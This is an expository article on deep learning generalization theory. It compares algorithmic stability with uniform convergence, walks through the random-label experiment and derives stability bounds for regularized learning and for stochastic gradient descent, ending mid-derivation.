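# Stability of gradient methods and uniform convergence as explanations of why overparameterized networks generalize

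## The generalization puzzle and two ways to bound the gap

Generalization is a model's ability to predict well on data it was not trained on. Deep neural networks generalize well, and nobody has a complete account of why. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) still describes networks as generalizing better than classical learning theory can guarantee or explain. Many successful networks are overparameterized, meaning they have enough adjustable parameters to fit their training examples whatever the labels. By older reasoning, such a model should memorize its examples and do badly on new data.

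The stability explanation starts from the training algorithm. If replacing one training example barely changes the resulting model, then the model cannot depend heavily on any one example, and it should perform about as well on new data as on the training data. The uniform convergence explanation starts from the set of functions the network could end up computing. The goal is to show that training performance is close to performance on new data for every function in that set at once. Both approaches give a bound on the gap between training performance and performance on new data.

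### Risk, gap and gradient descent

A training set $S$ consists of $n$ examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$, independent draws from an unknown distribution $D$. In classification, each example is an input (a photograph, say) together with its label. A vector of parameters $w$ fixes the model, and a loss $f(w;z)$ scores how badly that model does on example $z$. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, which makes the average loss an error rate. Two averages matter:

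$$R(w)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\,f(w;z),\qquad R_S(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(w;z_i).$$

The population risk $R(w)$ is the expected loss on new data, and the empirical risk $R_S(w)$ is the average loss on the training set. The generalization gap is $R(w)-R_S(w)$ for the trained model. The excess risk is $R(w)$ minus the lowest population risk of any allowed model.

Suppose a spam filter mislabels 4 of the 200 emails in its training set and 9% of all future mail. Its empirical risk is 2%, its population risk is 9%, and its generalization gap is 7 percentage points. If the best filter of the same kind would mislabel 5% of future mail, the excess risk is 4 points. A filter with a small gap can still perform badly. For example, a filter that lets everything through might mislabel 40% of both the training mail and future mail, giving it a gap of zero but an excess risk of 35 points.

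Nobody can compute $R(w)$ exactly because $D$ is unknown, so researchers estimate it by the error on a held-out test set.

Training usually means gradient descent. Full-batch gradient descent (GD) starts from random parameters and repeatedly moves them a small step against the gradient of the empirical risk:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(w_t;z_i),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) replaces the average over all $n$ examples with the gradient on one example or a small batch, so each step is cheaper and noisier. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. The 0-or-1 loss has no useful gradient, so practitioners run these updates on a smoother substitute and report the error rate afterwards.

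### The random-label experiment

Classical bounds on the gap grow with the size of the model. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) gives the standard form, in which the gap is, with high probability, at most a constant times $\sqrt{p/n}$, where $p$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of training examples. This bound is vacuous once $p$ reaches $n$, because an error rate can never exceed 100%. The traditional advice was therefore to keep the model small, penalize large parameters, or stop training before the model fits the data perfectly, but deep networks generalize well without any of these measures.

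In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They then replaced every training label with a random one, so that a picture of a dog might be labeled "airplane", and trained the same networks again with the same step sizes. Two of the networks were small versions of Inception and AlexNet, convolutional designs for images. The others were fully connected networks with hidden layers of 512 units. The runs below used no explicit regularization, meaning techniques such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) that discourage overfitting.

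| Network | Parameters | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 14.25% | 0% | 90.22% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 23.93% | 0.18% | 90.14% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 47.61% | 0% | 89.52% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 49.49% | 0.66% | 89.39% |

All four networks reached zero training error on the true labels and came within a percentage point of it on the random labels. Their test error on the random labels was 90%, the same as guessing blindly among ten classes. Changing only the labels increased Inception's generalization gap from 14 points to 90.

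The networks also fitted the training set when Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with Gaussian noise. When only a fraction of the labels were randomized, the networks still fitted all the labels, and test error climbed steadily towards 90% as the fraction rose. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without any retuning, and 91.18% with weight decay and dropout (random deletion of units during training). The one exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels. Otherwise, training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels. Hardt and Recht observe in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) that optimization keeps working even when generalization is no better than guessing.

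A short theorem in the same work shows that a network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on any $n$ distinct points in $d$ dimensions. The construction projects the points onto a line at distinct positions, then puts one hinge unit (zero up to a threshold, rising linearly after it) just before each point. The output at the first point depends only on the first unit, the output at the second point only on the first two, and so on, so the output weights can be solved for one at a time. For CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this takes 102,352 weights, far fewer than any network in the table has.

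A bound that depends only on the architecture and on $n$ has to hold for every data distribution, including one with random labels. The true gap with random labels is about 90 points, so the bound must be at least 90 points. The architecture and $n$ are the same with the real labels, so the bound is still at least 90 points. Inception's gap there is 14 points, so the bound is correct but too loose to be useful.

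*Bounding generalization error with input compression* (2022) makes the minor objection that a bound need not hold exactly in this experiment, because the training labels are random and the test labels are real, so the two sets come from different distributions. That is true, but capacity still doesn't explain why networks generalize. If the test labels are random too, the distributions match, and any classifier is wrong on 90% of new examples.

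Rademacher complexity, one of the standard measures of capacity, makes the link almost literal. For a class $\mathcal{H}$ of functions it is

$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(\mathcal{H})=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\Big[\,\sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\;\frac{\sigma_1 h(x_1)+\cdots+\sigma_n h(x_n)}{n}\,\Big],$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. This is the average success of the class at matching random signs on the training inputs. A class of functions with values between $-1$ and $1$ that can match every pattern scores 1, the maximum, and the resulting bound is vacuous.

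The 2026 essay *the paper that killed deep learning theory* recalls cautious optimism in early 2016, before the experiment, that theorists would find the sense in which trained networks are simple. It also concedes that its title exaggerates. The result rules out any explanation based only on the class of functions, or on properties of the algorithm that don't depend on the data. An explanation that takes the labels into account remains possible, and much of the later work looks for one.

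### Why a low training error can mislead

There is a setting in which the average loss on a sample is an excellent guide. Fix the parameters $w$ before drawing the data. The losses $f(w;z_1),\dots,f(w;z_n)$ are then independent draws with mean $R(w)$, and if they lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\Pr\big[R(w)-R_S(w)\ge t\big]\le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

With 10,000 examples, the sample error understates the population risk by 1.3 percentage points or more in fewer than one in twenty draws. This bound does not depend on the number of parameters, which is why a held-out test set works for a network of any size.

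The same inequality does not apply to the trained model, because the model is a function of the examples that the average runs over, so its losses on them are no longer independent draws with mean $R(w)$. Suppose 1,024 people each write down a different sequence of guesses for ten coin flips, so that together they cover every possible sequence. Each person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect score, but one of them always gets one. If we pick that person after the flips, their empirical risk is always zero, even though their population risk is 50%.

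Nagarajan explains the failure in terms of bad datasets, those on which a model's error is much lower than its error on new data. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that such datasets are rare for each fixed model, but it doesn't identify them, and they can differ from model to model. The inequality therefore doesn't rule out an algorithm that chooses, for every dataset, a model for which that dataset is bad.

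### Uniform convergence and uniform stability

Uniform convergence repairs the argument by covering every model that the algorithm might choose. Take a class $\mathcal{W}$ that is certain to contain the trained model. In the version that Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, use, the uniform convergence bound is the smallest $\epsilon_{\text{unif}}(n,\delta)$ for which

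$$\Pr_{S}\left[\;\sup_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\big|R(w)-R_S(w)\big|\le\epsilon_{\text{unif}}(n,\delta)\right]\ge 1-\delta.$$

Because the supremum is inside the probability, the two risks are close for all models in $\mathcal{W}$ at once, except on one rare set of bad datasets. It therefore doesn't matter how the algorithm chooses among the models. The size of the supremum depends on what $\mathcal{W}$ contains. For the coin guessers, it is 50 points on every draw. For all settings of a large network's weights, the random-label experiment shows that it is nearly as large as it can be. A useful bound needs a smaller class, such as networks whose weights stay within some distance of their starting values, and a reason why training stays inside that class.

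Uniform stability bounds the gap for a specific algorithm instead of for a whole function class. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, took this approach because an algorithm may never explore most of the functions available to it. They trace the idea to work in the 1970s by Rogers, Devroye and Wagner on the $k$-nearest-neighbour rule, which labels a new point using the $k$ closest training points. The rule can represent functions of unlimited complexity, so capacity bounds are uninformative, but changing one training point affects only nearby predictions.

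Write $A(S)$ for the parameters that algorithm $A$ produces from $S$. In the form given by Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, $A$ is $\epsilon$-uniformly stable if, for all datasets $S$ and $S'$ of size $n$ that differ in at most one example,

$$\sup_{z}\;\mathbb{E}_A\big[f(A(S);z)-f(A(S');z)\big]\le\epsilon.$$

The expectation is over the algorithm's randomness, such as the order in which SGD visits the examples. Bousquet and Elisseeff define stability by removing an example, while Hardt and colleagues replace one. The stability constant for replacement is at most twice the constant for removal. For a simple example, suppose the algorithm outputs the average $w$ of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, and its loss on a number $z$ is the distance $|w-z|$. Replacing one of the $n$ numbers moves the average by at most $1/n$, so the algorithm is $1/n$-uniformly stable.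 Hardt and colleagues prove that the expected gap of an $\epsilon$-uniformly stable algorithm is at most $\epsilon$, for any distribution and any number of parameters.

The stability bound $\epsilon$ must hold for any distribution, including one with random labels. If the training set contains an image with a random label, the network learns to reproduce that label. If another image replaces it, the network can only guess the old label, with a 90% chance of being wrong. The replacement raises the expected loss at the original image from 0 to 0.9, so $\epsilon$ is at least 0.9 for this training procedure, even when it runs on real labels. Zhang and colleagues drew this conclusion, and two of them, Hardt and Recht, had written the stability analysis of SGD. They called for a weaker notion of stability that takes the data into account. On-average stability is the natural candidate. It measures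 the expected change in loss at a training example when a fresh one replaces it, averaged over the actual distribution. This avoids the worst-case dataset but is harder to establish.

Both explanations therefore need definitions that take the algorithm and the data into account. Defenders of stability claim that networks generalize because gradient descent, run on realistic data, produces a model that depends only slightly on any single example. Defenders of uniform convergence claim that they generalize because gradient descent on such data ends up in a restricted set of functions, small enough that empirical and population risk are close for every function in it.

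### Five tests for an explanation

A tight bound doesn't necessarily explain why a network generalizes. The error on a held-out test set, plus a small margin from Hoeffding's inequality, is a very accurate bound, but Nagarajan points out that it amounts to saying that the network does well on unseen data because it did well on unseen data. Nagarajan therefore restricts the explanation to information the learner had, which is normally just the training set.

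Within that restriction, Nagarajan and Kolter list five things that a bound on the gap should do. They wrote the list for uniform convergence, before constructing examples in which uniform convergence provably fails, but none of the five is specific to that approach.

1. The bound should be small, ideally below the trivial value of 1 for an error rate.
2. It should vary with the network's width and depth as the gap itself does. In practice wider networks often have smaller gaps, so the bound should shrink with width too.
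3. It should apply to the network that SGD actually produced, without compression, added noise or explicit regularization.
4. It should grow as the proportion of randomly flipped training labels grows.
5. It should fall with the number of training examples at the rate at which the gap falls.

They added the fifth test themselves. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until each network classified 99% of its training data correctly by a fixed margin. Test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so doubling the data cut the error by about a quarter. As of 2019, they knew of no bound that passed even the first four tests together.

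The old $\sqrt{p/n}$ bound applies to the unmodified network and falls as $n^{-0.5}$, close to the measured rate, so it does well on the third and fifth tests. But it grows with width and does not account for label noise. For Inception on CIFAR-10, leaving out the constant, it comes to 5.7, or an error rate of 570%.

The tests don't all deserve the same weight. Theoretical tools are imprecise about constants, and a factor of ten lost in a proof can push an otherwise informative bound above 1. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, likewise acknowledges that a uniform convergence bound can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data exactly. Nagarajan considers the wrong dependence on sample size a more fundamental flaw than failing to capture the small variations in the gap caused by other training settings, but acknowledges that how much each test should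 count is partly a matter of judgement.

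## From insensitivity to one example to a generalization bound

### The replace-one identity

A uniformly stable algorithm with constant $\gamma$ (the $\epsilon$ of the earlier definition) has an expected gap of at most $\gamma$. The proof's only assumption about the data is that a training example and a fresh example are independent draws from the same distribution, so swapping them leaves every expectation unchanged.

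Draw a training set $S=(z_1,\dots,z_n)$ and one more example $z'$ from $D$. Write $S^{(i)}$ for the training set with $z'$ in place of $z_i$. Training on $S^{(i)}$ makes no use of $z_i$, so the loss at $z_i$ is a fair test of the resulting model, and for every $i$

$$\mathbb{E}\,R(A(S))=\mathbb{E}\,f(A(S^{(i)});z_i).$$

The empirical risk instead averages the losses $f(A(S);z_i)$ at examples that the algorithm did use. Subtracting one from the other gives

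$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(A(S))-R_S(A(S))\big]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\big[f(A(S^{(i)});z_i)-f(A(S);z_i)\big].$$

The right-hand side of the identity is on-average stability. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove the identity for algorithms that ignore the order of the examples, and averaging over $i$ removes that condition. Under uniform stability, every term on the right is at most $\gamma$, so the expected gap is also at most $\gamma$. The number of parameters does not appear in this bound. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that the definition of uniform stability doesn't favour any particular form of hypothesis.

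To check the bound on a simple case, let the algorithm output the mean $w$ of its $n$ training numbers, with loss $(w-z)^2$, and let the data distribution $D$ have variance $\sigma^2$. The expected population risk is $\sigma^2(1+1/n)$ and the expected empirical risk is $\sigma^2(1-1/n)$, so the gap is $2\sigma^2/n$. If the numbers lie between 0 and 1, then $\sigma^2$ is at most 1/4 and the gap is at most $1/(2n)$. Uniform stability bounds the gap by $2/n$, which is at least four times too large but has the right dependence on $n$.

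The identity equates the gap with on-average stability, so it does not by itself explain why the gap is small. An algorithm with a gap of 90 points has an on-average stability of 90 points. Explaining a small gap requires a separate argument that the particular algorithm is stable.

### From nearest neighbours to regularized learning

The first such arguments concerned nearest-neighbour rules. *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules* (Rogers and Wagner, 1978) studied them as part of a wider family, the $k$-local rules. Removing one example can change the predicted label of a fresh point only if that example was among the point's $k$ nearest. By symmetry, the probability that it was among them is $k/n$, whatever the distribution.

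Training error is useless for the simplest of these rules, $k=1$, because every training example is its own nearest neighbour, so the error is zero (barring ties). The early bounds therefore concern the leave-one-out error, which is the average error when each example's label is predicted from the other $n-1$ examples. *Distribution free inequalities for the deleted and holdout error estimates* (Devroye and Wagner, 1979) quotes Rogers and Wagner's bound of $(0.25+6k)/n+4k/n^2$ on the mean squared difference between this estimate and the true error. For one neighbour and 10,000 examples, the root-mean-square difference is at most 2.5 percentage points. Devroye and Wagner then proved bounds whose failure probability falls exponentially in $n$. Their companion paper, *Distribution free performance bounds for potential function rules* (1979), treats rules in which every training example votes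 with a weight that depends on its distance.

The idea may be slightly older. *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) credits its first use to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who in 1974 bounded the expected error of what is now called the hard-margin support vector machine.

Bousquet and Elisseeff extended the approach in 2002 to algorithms that search a whole space of functions. Their main example is regularized risk minimization, which adds a penalty on large parameters to the empirical risk:

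$$F_S(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(w;z_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

Assume that the loss is convex in $w$ and that its slope is at most $L$. The penalty makes $F_S$ strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as fast as a parabola with curvature $\lambda$. If $w$ minimizes $F_S$, then any other point $u$ satisfies

$$F_S(u)\ge F_S(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|u-w\|^2.$$

Now let $w'$ minimize $F_{S'}$, where $S'$ has $z'$ in place of $z_i$. Apply the inequality to $F_S$ at $u=w'$, apply its counterpart for $F_{S'}$ at $u=w$, and add the two. The penalties cancel, and so do the losses on the $n-1$ shared examples, leaving

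$$\lambda\|w-w'\|^2\le\frac1n\big[f(w';z_i)-f(w;z_i)\big]+\frac1n\big[f(w;z')-f(w';z')\big]\le\frac{2L}{n}\|w-w'\|.$$

So the minimizer moves by at most $2L/(\lambda n)$. The loss at any test point moves by at most $L$ times that distance, which gives

$$\gamma\le\frac{2L^2}{\lambda n}.$$

The dimension of $w$ does not appear in the bound. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove the equivalent bound for kernel methods such as support vector machines, where the function space can have infinitely many dimensions.

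If $L=1$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\lambda=0.02$, then $\gamma$ is at most 0.01, so for a loss between 0 and 1 the expected gap is at most one percentage point. With $\lambda=0.0001$ the bound is 2, which is vacuous because the gap can't exceed 1.

With $\lambda=10$ it is 0.00002, but the model has hardly learned anything, because the penalty keeps $\|w\|$ below $L/\lambda=0.1$. Test error can be high even when the gap is small, as with the spam filter that lets everything through.

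To bound the test error itself, compare the trained model with the best parameters $w^*$ in the unit ball. The trained model minimizes $F_S$, so its empirical risk is at most $F_S(w^*)$, whose expectation is at most $R(w^*)+\lambda/2$. Adding the stability bound gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,R(A(S))-R(w^*)\le\frac{\lambda}{2}+\frac{2L^2}{\lambda n}.$$

For $L=1$ the right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda=2/\sqrt n$, where both terms equal $1/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 examples, this gives the $\lambda=0.02$ used above, and the expected excess risk is at most two points. The guarantee is therefore best at $\gamma=1/\sqrt n$. Making the algorithm more stable than that raises the training loss by more than it reduces the gap.

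Bousquet and Elisseeff concluded that an algorithm that is stable in their sense cannot simply minimize the empirical risk and must accept a significant number of training errors. This limitation matters for overparameterized networks, which routinely make no training errors.

### Why a bound on the average is not enough

The identity averages over all the training sets that $D$ might produce, but a practitioner has only one. The gap can also be negative, so large gaps of opposite sign can cancel in the average. *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) gives a practical reason to bound the probability of a large gap. People tune settings by training many times and keeping the best result on the training data. If each of 100 runs has a probability $\delta$ of violating its bound, the chance that at least one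 does can approach $100\delta$. The bound must therefore hold for very small $\delta$ without growing much.

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, split the gap into two parts. Let $\bar f(z)$ be the average loss at $z$ of models trained on independent datasets, and write $f_S(z)$ for $f(A(S);z)$. Then

$$R(A(S))-R_S(A(S))=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z(f_S-\bar f)(z)-\frac1n\sum_i(f_S-\bar f)(z_i)}_{\text{stability error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z\bar f(z)-\frac1n\sum_i\bar f(z_i)}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

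The function $\bar f$ doesn't depend on the training set, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the sampling error as it does to a model chosen in advance. For a loss between 0 and 1, this error is of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ with probability $1-\delta$. Even an algorithm that always returns the same model has this error. The size of the stability error took 24 years to settle.

Bousquet and Elisseeff used McDiarmid's inequality. By this inequality, if replacing any one of $n$ independent inputs changes a quantity by at most $c$, that quantity exceeds its mean by more than $c\sqrt{n\log(1/\delta)/2}$ with probability at most $\delta$. Replacing one training example changes the population risk by at most $\gamma$ and the empirical risk by at most $\gamma+1/n$, so it changes the gap between them by at most $c=2\gamma+1/n$. The stability term in the resulting bound is of order $\gamma\sqrt{n\log(1/\delta)}$,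 a factor of $\sqrt n$ worse than the bound on the average gap.

For the regularized learner with $n=10{,}000$ and $\gamma=0.01$, the expected gap is at most one point. At 95% confidence, McDiarmid's inequality allows a deviation of

$$0.0201\times\sqrt{10{,}000\times 3.0/2}\approx2.46,$$

or 246 percentage points. More data would not help, since $\gamma\sqrt n=1$ for every $n$ when $\gamma=1/\sqrt n$.

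Iterative algorithms have the same problem. Feldman and Vondrák note that the stability constant of gradient descent on smooth convex losses depends on the sum of its step sizes, and that limiting this sum also limits how far the training loss can fall. The best balance between stability and training loss is again at $\gamma$ of order $1/\sqrt n$. The 2002 bound was therefore vacuous at the settings that were best in theory, and for these methods theorists could only state results that hold on average.

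### Removing the factor of $\sqrt n$

Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy explain where the 2002 argument is loose. For each example $i$, they define $g_i$ as the population risk of $A(S^{(i)})$ minus its loss at $z_i$, averaged over the replacement $z'$. The gap is within $2\gamma$ of the average of $g_1,\dots,g_n$. Each $g_i$ has mean zero when the other examples are fixed, because $A(S^{(i)})$ was not trained on $z_i$. Changing any other example $z_j$ changes $g_i$ by at most $2\gamma$.

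These properties make the terms nearly uncorrelated. For $i\neq j$, subtract from $g_i$ its value with $z_j$ redrawn, and from $g_j$ its value with $z_i$ redrawn. The extra products have mean zero, so $\mathbb{E}[g_ig_j]$ equals the expected product of two differences, each at most $2\gamma$ in size. Hence $|\mathbb{E}[g_ig_j]|\le4\gamma^2$ and

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac1n\sum_i g_i\Big)^2\Big]\le4\gamma^2+\frac1n.$$

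The 2002 argument ignores this near-independence. It would give the same stability error if all $n$ terms were copies of a single variable.

With $n=10{,}000$ and $\gamma=0.01$, the root mean square of the gap is at most $2\gamma+\sqrt{4\gamma^2+1/n}\approx0.042$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the gap is below 19 points with 95% confidence. This bound is loose but not vacuous, and it has no hidden constants. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2018) first proved that the mean squared gap is of order $\gamma^2+1/n$.

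The bound from Chebyshev's inequality, however, grows like $1/\sqrt\delta$, so it is weak for small $\delta$. In the same 2018 work, Feldman and Vondrák used tools from differential privacy to prove a stability error of order $\sqrt{\gamma\log(1/\delta)}$. Their 2019 paper includes a simpler argument that reduces the problem to the gap on a subset of $n'$ examples, where the 2002 argument gives about $\gamma\sqrt{n'}+1/\sqrt{n'}$. Choosing $n'=1/\gamma$ minimizes this at $2\sqrt\gamma$. When $\gamma=0.01$, the subset has 100 examples and the bound is 0.2, up to constants.

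They then applied such a reduction recursively, with $\log n$ levels, and reached $\gamma\log n\log(n/\delta)$. Bousquet and colleagues replaced the recursion with a sum over blocks of examples, with sizes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each block size contributes a term of order $\gamma\log(1/\delta)$, and there are about $\log_2 n$ sizes, so the total is $\gamma\log n\log(1/\delta)$. They asked whether the remaining $\log n$ factor was necessary.

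It wasn't. In August 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, controlled all the interactions at once instead of block by block, and obtained

$$|R(A(S))-R_S(A(S))|\lesssim\gamma\log(1/\delta)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. The table evaluates each stability term at $\gamma=1/\sqrt n$ and 95% confidence, with constant factors dropped.

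| Year | Stability error | $n=10{,}000$ | $n=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $\gamma\sqrt{n\log(1/\delta)}$ | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 2018 | $\sqrt{\gamma\log(1/\delta)}$ | 0.17 | 0.055 |
| 2019 | $\gamma\log n\log(n/\delta)$ | 1.12 | 0.23 |
| 2020 | $\gamma\log n\log(1/\delta)$ | 0.28 | 0.041 |
| 2026 | $\gamma\log(1/\delta)$ | 0.030 | 0.0030 |

The logarithms matter at realistic sample sizes. At 10,000 examples, the 2018 term is smaller than either of the next two terms, although they shrink faster as $n$ grows. At that size, only the 2026 term is close to the sampling error, which is about 0.017 on the same scale.

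The dropped constants also matter. The August paper bounds the $p$-th moment of the gap by $33p\gamma+\sqrt{2p/n}$. Markov's inequality converts this to a bound at 95% confidence, which is still above 1 at $n=10{,}000$ and $\gamma=0.01$. With $\gamma=1/\sqrt n$, the converted bound drops below 1 at about 76,000 examples and keeps falling, while the 2002 bound stays above 1 for every $n$. At 10,000 examples, the simple variance calculation still gives the better guarantee.

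Two constructions limit how much a cleverer proof could improve the order. Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, had already constructed a stable algorithm whose gap is of order $\gamma+1/\sqrt n$ with constant probability. Also in August 2026, Dewasurendra, in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, constructed one with bounded loss whose gap reaches order $\gamma\log(1/\delta)+\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ with probability at least $\delta$, for all $\delta$ down to exponentially small values. Dewasurendra's learner is artificial. Its inputs have a number of random features that is typically exponential in $n$, so that one of them looks misleadingly informative at the right rate. Real optimizers may well do better, but proving this would require more than uniform stability and bounded loss, such as curvature or properties of the data.

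*Algorithmic Stability I* proves its own matching lower bound and extends the upper bound from losses to gradients. For strongly convex losses, it also proves a high-probability excess risk bound of order $L^2\log(1/\delta)/(\lambda n)$. Earlier bounds had either an extra $\log n$ or a factor of $1/\delta$ in place of $\log(1/\delta)$.

These bounds apply to deterministic algorithms, such as full-batch gradient descent from a fixed starting point. SGD also depends on the random order of the examples. *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil, 2005) extended the definitions to randomized algorithms. Feldman and Vondrák showed in 2019 that, for most standard ways of choosing batches, requiring the guarantee to also hold with high probability over SGD's randomness loosens the bound by at most another logarithmic factor.

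### What each notion takes a supremum over

Definitions of stability differ mainly in which choices they take the worst case over and which they average over. In the table, "position" means which of the $n$ examples is replaced.

| Notion | Worst case over | Average over |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Training sets, replacements, positions, test points | Only the algorithm's own randomness |
| Pointwise uniform | Training sets, replacements, test points | Positions |
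| Data-dependent | Positions | Training sets and replacements from $D$ |
| On-average | Nothing | Training sets, replacements, positions |

The uniform stability constant is the largest of the four, and the on-average constant is the smallest. *High-Probability Generalization Bounds for Pointwise Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Fan and Lei) introduces the pointwise version because SGD can be more sensitive to some positions than to others, and shows that a root mean square over positions can replace the maximum in the high-probability bound. Data-dependent stability fixes the distribution, and for SGD usually the starting point too, so its constant can be small on easy data and large on random labels. Like on-average stability, it measures the loss at the swapped example. *Almost-Everywhere Algorithmic Stability and Generalization Error* (Kutin and Niyogi, 2002) uses an intermediate definition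 that allows stability to fail on a rare set of training sets, and still bounds the generalization gap without uniform convergence.

Averaging weakens the guarantee. On-average stability controls the expected gap exactly but gives no high-probability bound. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove a bound from a slightly stronger average, $\beta$, the expected absolute change in loss at a training example when the algorithm loses that example. For a loss between 0 and 1, the gap is at most

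$$\sqrt{\frac{1+12n\beta}{2n\delta}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. With $n=10{,}000$ and $\beta=1/n$, that is 11 points at 95% confidence but 81 points at 99.9%.

Because uniform stability measures the worst case, its constant can only be 0 or 1 for a deterministic classifier with the 0-or-1 loss. It is 0 if the algorithm's predictions never depend on the training data, and 1 if replacing a single training example can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore used a loss that falls gradually from 1 to 0 as the classifier becomes more confident in the right label.

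Stability also depends on where the loss is measured. Replacing one of $n$ examples changes the one-nearest-neighbour prediction at an unrelated fresh point with probability at most $2/n$. At the removed example, the expected loss rises from zero to the rule's test error. The rule is therefore very stable at fresh points but, unless its test error is low, unstable at its training points. Stability at fresh points makes the leave-one-out error reliable, but the identity for the training error requires stability at the training points.

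An overparameterized network with zero training error is in the same position, because its gap equals its population risk. If the labels are noisy, neither that risk nor the network's on-average stability can be zero. Bousquet and colleagues suggest that their bounds could cover such algorithms if the leave-one-out error replaced the training error and the definition of stability excluded test points that belong to the training set. They add that proving useful stability constants for realistic algorithms of this kind would take more work.

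## How stable stochastic and full-batch gradient descent are

The stability argument for regularized learning depends on the penalty, which gives the training objective a single minimum and keeps that minimum from moving far when one training example changes. Without a penalty, a network's training objective usually has many minima, and training often stops before reaching any of them. Hardt and colleagues therefore analysed the SGD updates. They bounded how far apart two runs can end up when one training example differs, using only the number and size of the steps and two properties of the loss.

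### Two runs on almost the same data

Suppose SGD runs on two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ only in example $i$, with the same starting point and the same random sequence of example indices. Let $\delta_t=\|w_t-w'_t\|$ be the distance between the two parameter vectors after $t$ steps. If the slope of the loss is at most $L$, the losses of the two final models differ by at most $L\delta_T$ at any test point, so a bound on the expected value of $\delta_T$ also bounds the expected difference in loss.

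With probability $1-1/n$, a step uses an example that the datasets share. Both runs then apply the same map $G(w)=w-\eta\nabla f(w;z)$, but at different points. For a convex loss that is also $\beta$-smooth, a standard inequality says that the gradients at two points $v$ and $w$ satisfy

$$\langle\nabla f(v)-\nabla f(w),\,v-w\rangle\ge\frac1\beta\|\nabla f(v)-\nabla f(w)\|^2.$$

Expanding the square of the new distance and substituting this inequality gives

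$$\|G(v)-G(w)\|^2\le\|v-w\|^2-\eta\Big(\frac2\beta-\eta\Big)\|\nabla f(v)-\nabla f(w)\|^2.$$

If $\eta\le2/\beta$, the last term can only reduce the distance, so a shared step never moves the runs farther apart. In one dimension, for example, a step on a parabola with curvature $a$ multiplies the distance by $|1-\eta a|$, which is at most 1 when $a$ lies between 0 and $2/\eta$.

With probability $1/n$, the step uses the example that differs. The runs may then move in opposite directions, each by at most $\eta L$, so the distance grows by at most $2\eta L$. Averaging over the two cases,

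$$\mathbb{E}\,\delta_{t+1}\le\mathbb{E}\,\delta_t+\frac{2\eta_tL}{n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\gamma\le\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t.$$

Smoothness is essential here. If a convex loss has corners, even a shared step can separate the runs, and the bound gets worse.

Let $L=1$, $n=50{,}000$ and $\eta=0.01$. Ten passes take 500,000 steps, so the step sizes sum to 5,000 and the bound is 0.2. After $k$ passes the bound is $2L^2\eta k$, which does not depend on $n$ because $T$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the two cancel. Ten passes over ten times as much data would therefore still give a bound of 0.2, and lowering it without making fewer passes would require a smaller step size.

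Smaller steps slow training, and Hardt and colleagues worked out the step size that best balances stability against training error for the average of the iterates $w_1,\dots,w_T$. Averaging halves the stability bound, to 0.1 in the example. If training starts at distance 1 from a minimizer of the empirical risk, the classical bound on the remaining training error adds 0.005. Reducing the step to about 0.0003 balances the two bounds, and the expected excess risk after ten passes is then at most 0.0065, compared with a bound of 0.0077 for a single pass. More passes are therefore harmless in the convex case, provided the steps shrink accordingly.

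Strong convexity removes the dependence on training time. If every loss has curvature at least $\lambda$, and $\eta\le1/\beta$, a shared step shrinks the distance by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$. The expected distance then settles where this shrinkage balances the average push of $2\eta L/n$, which gives

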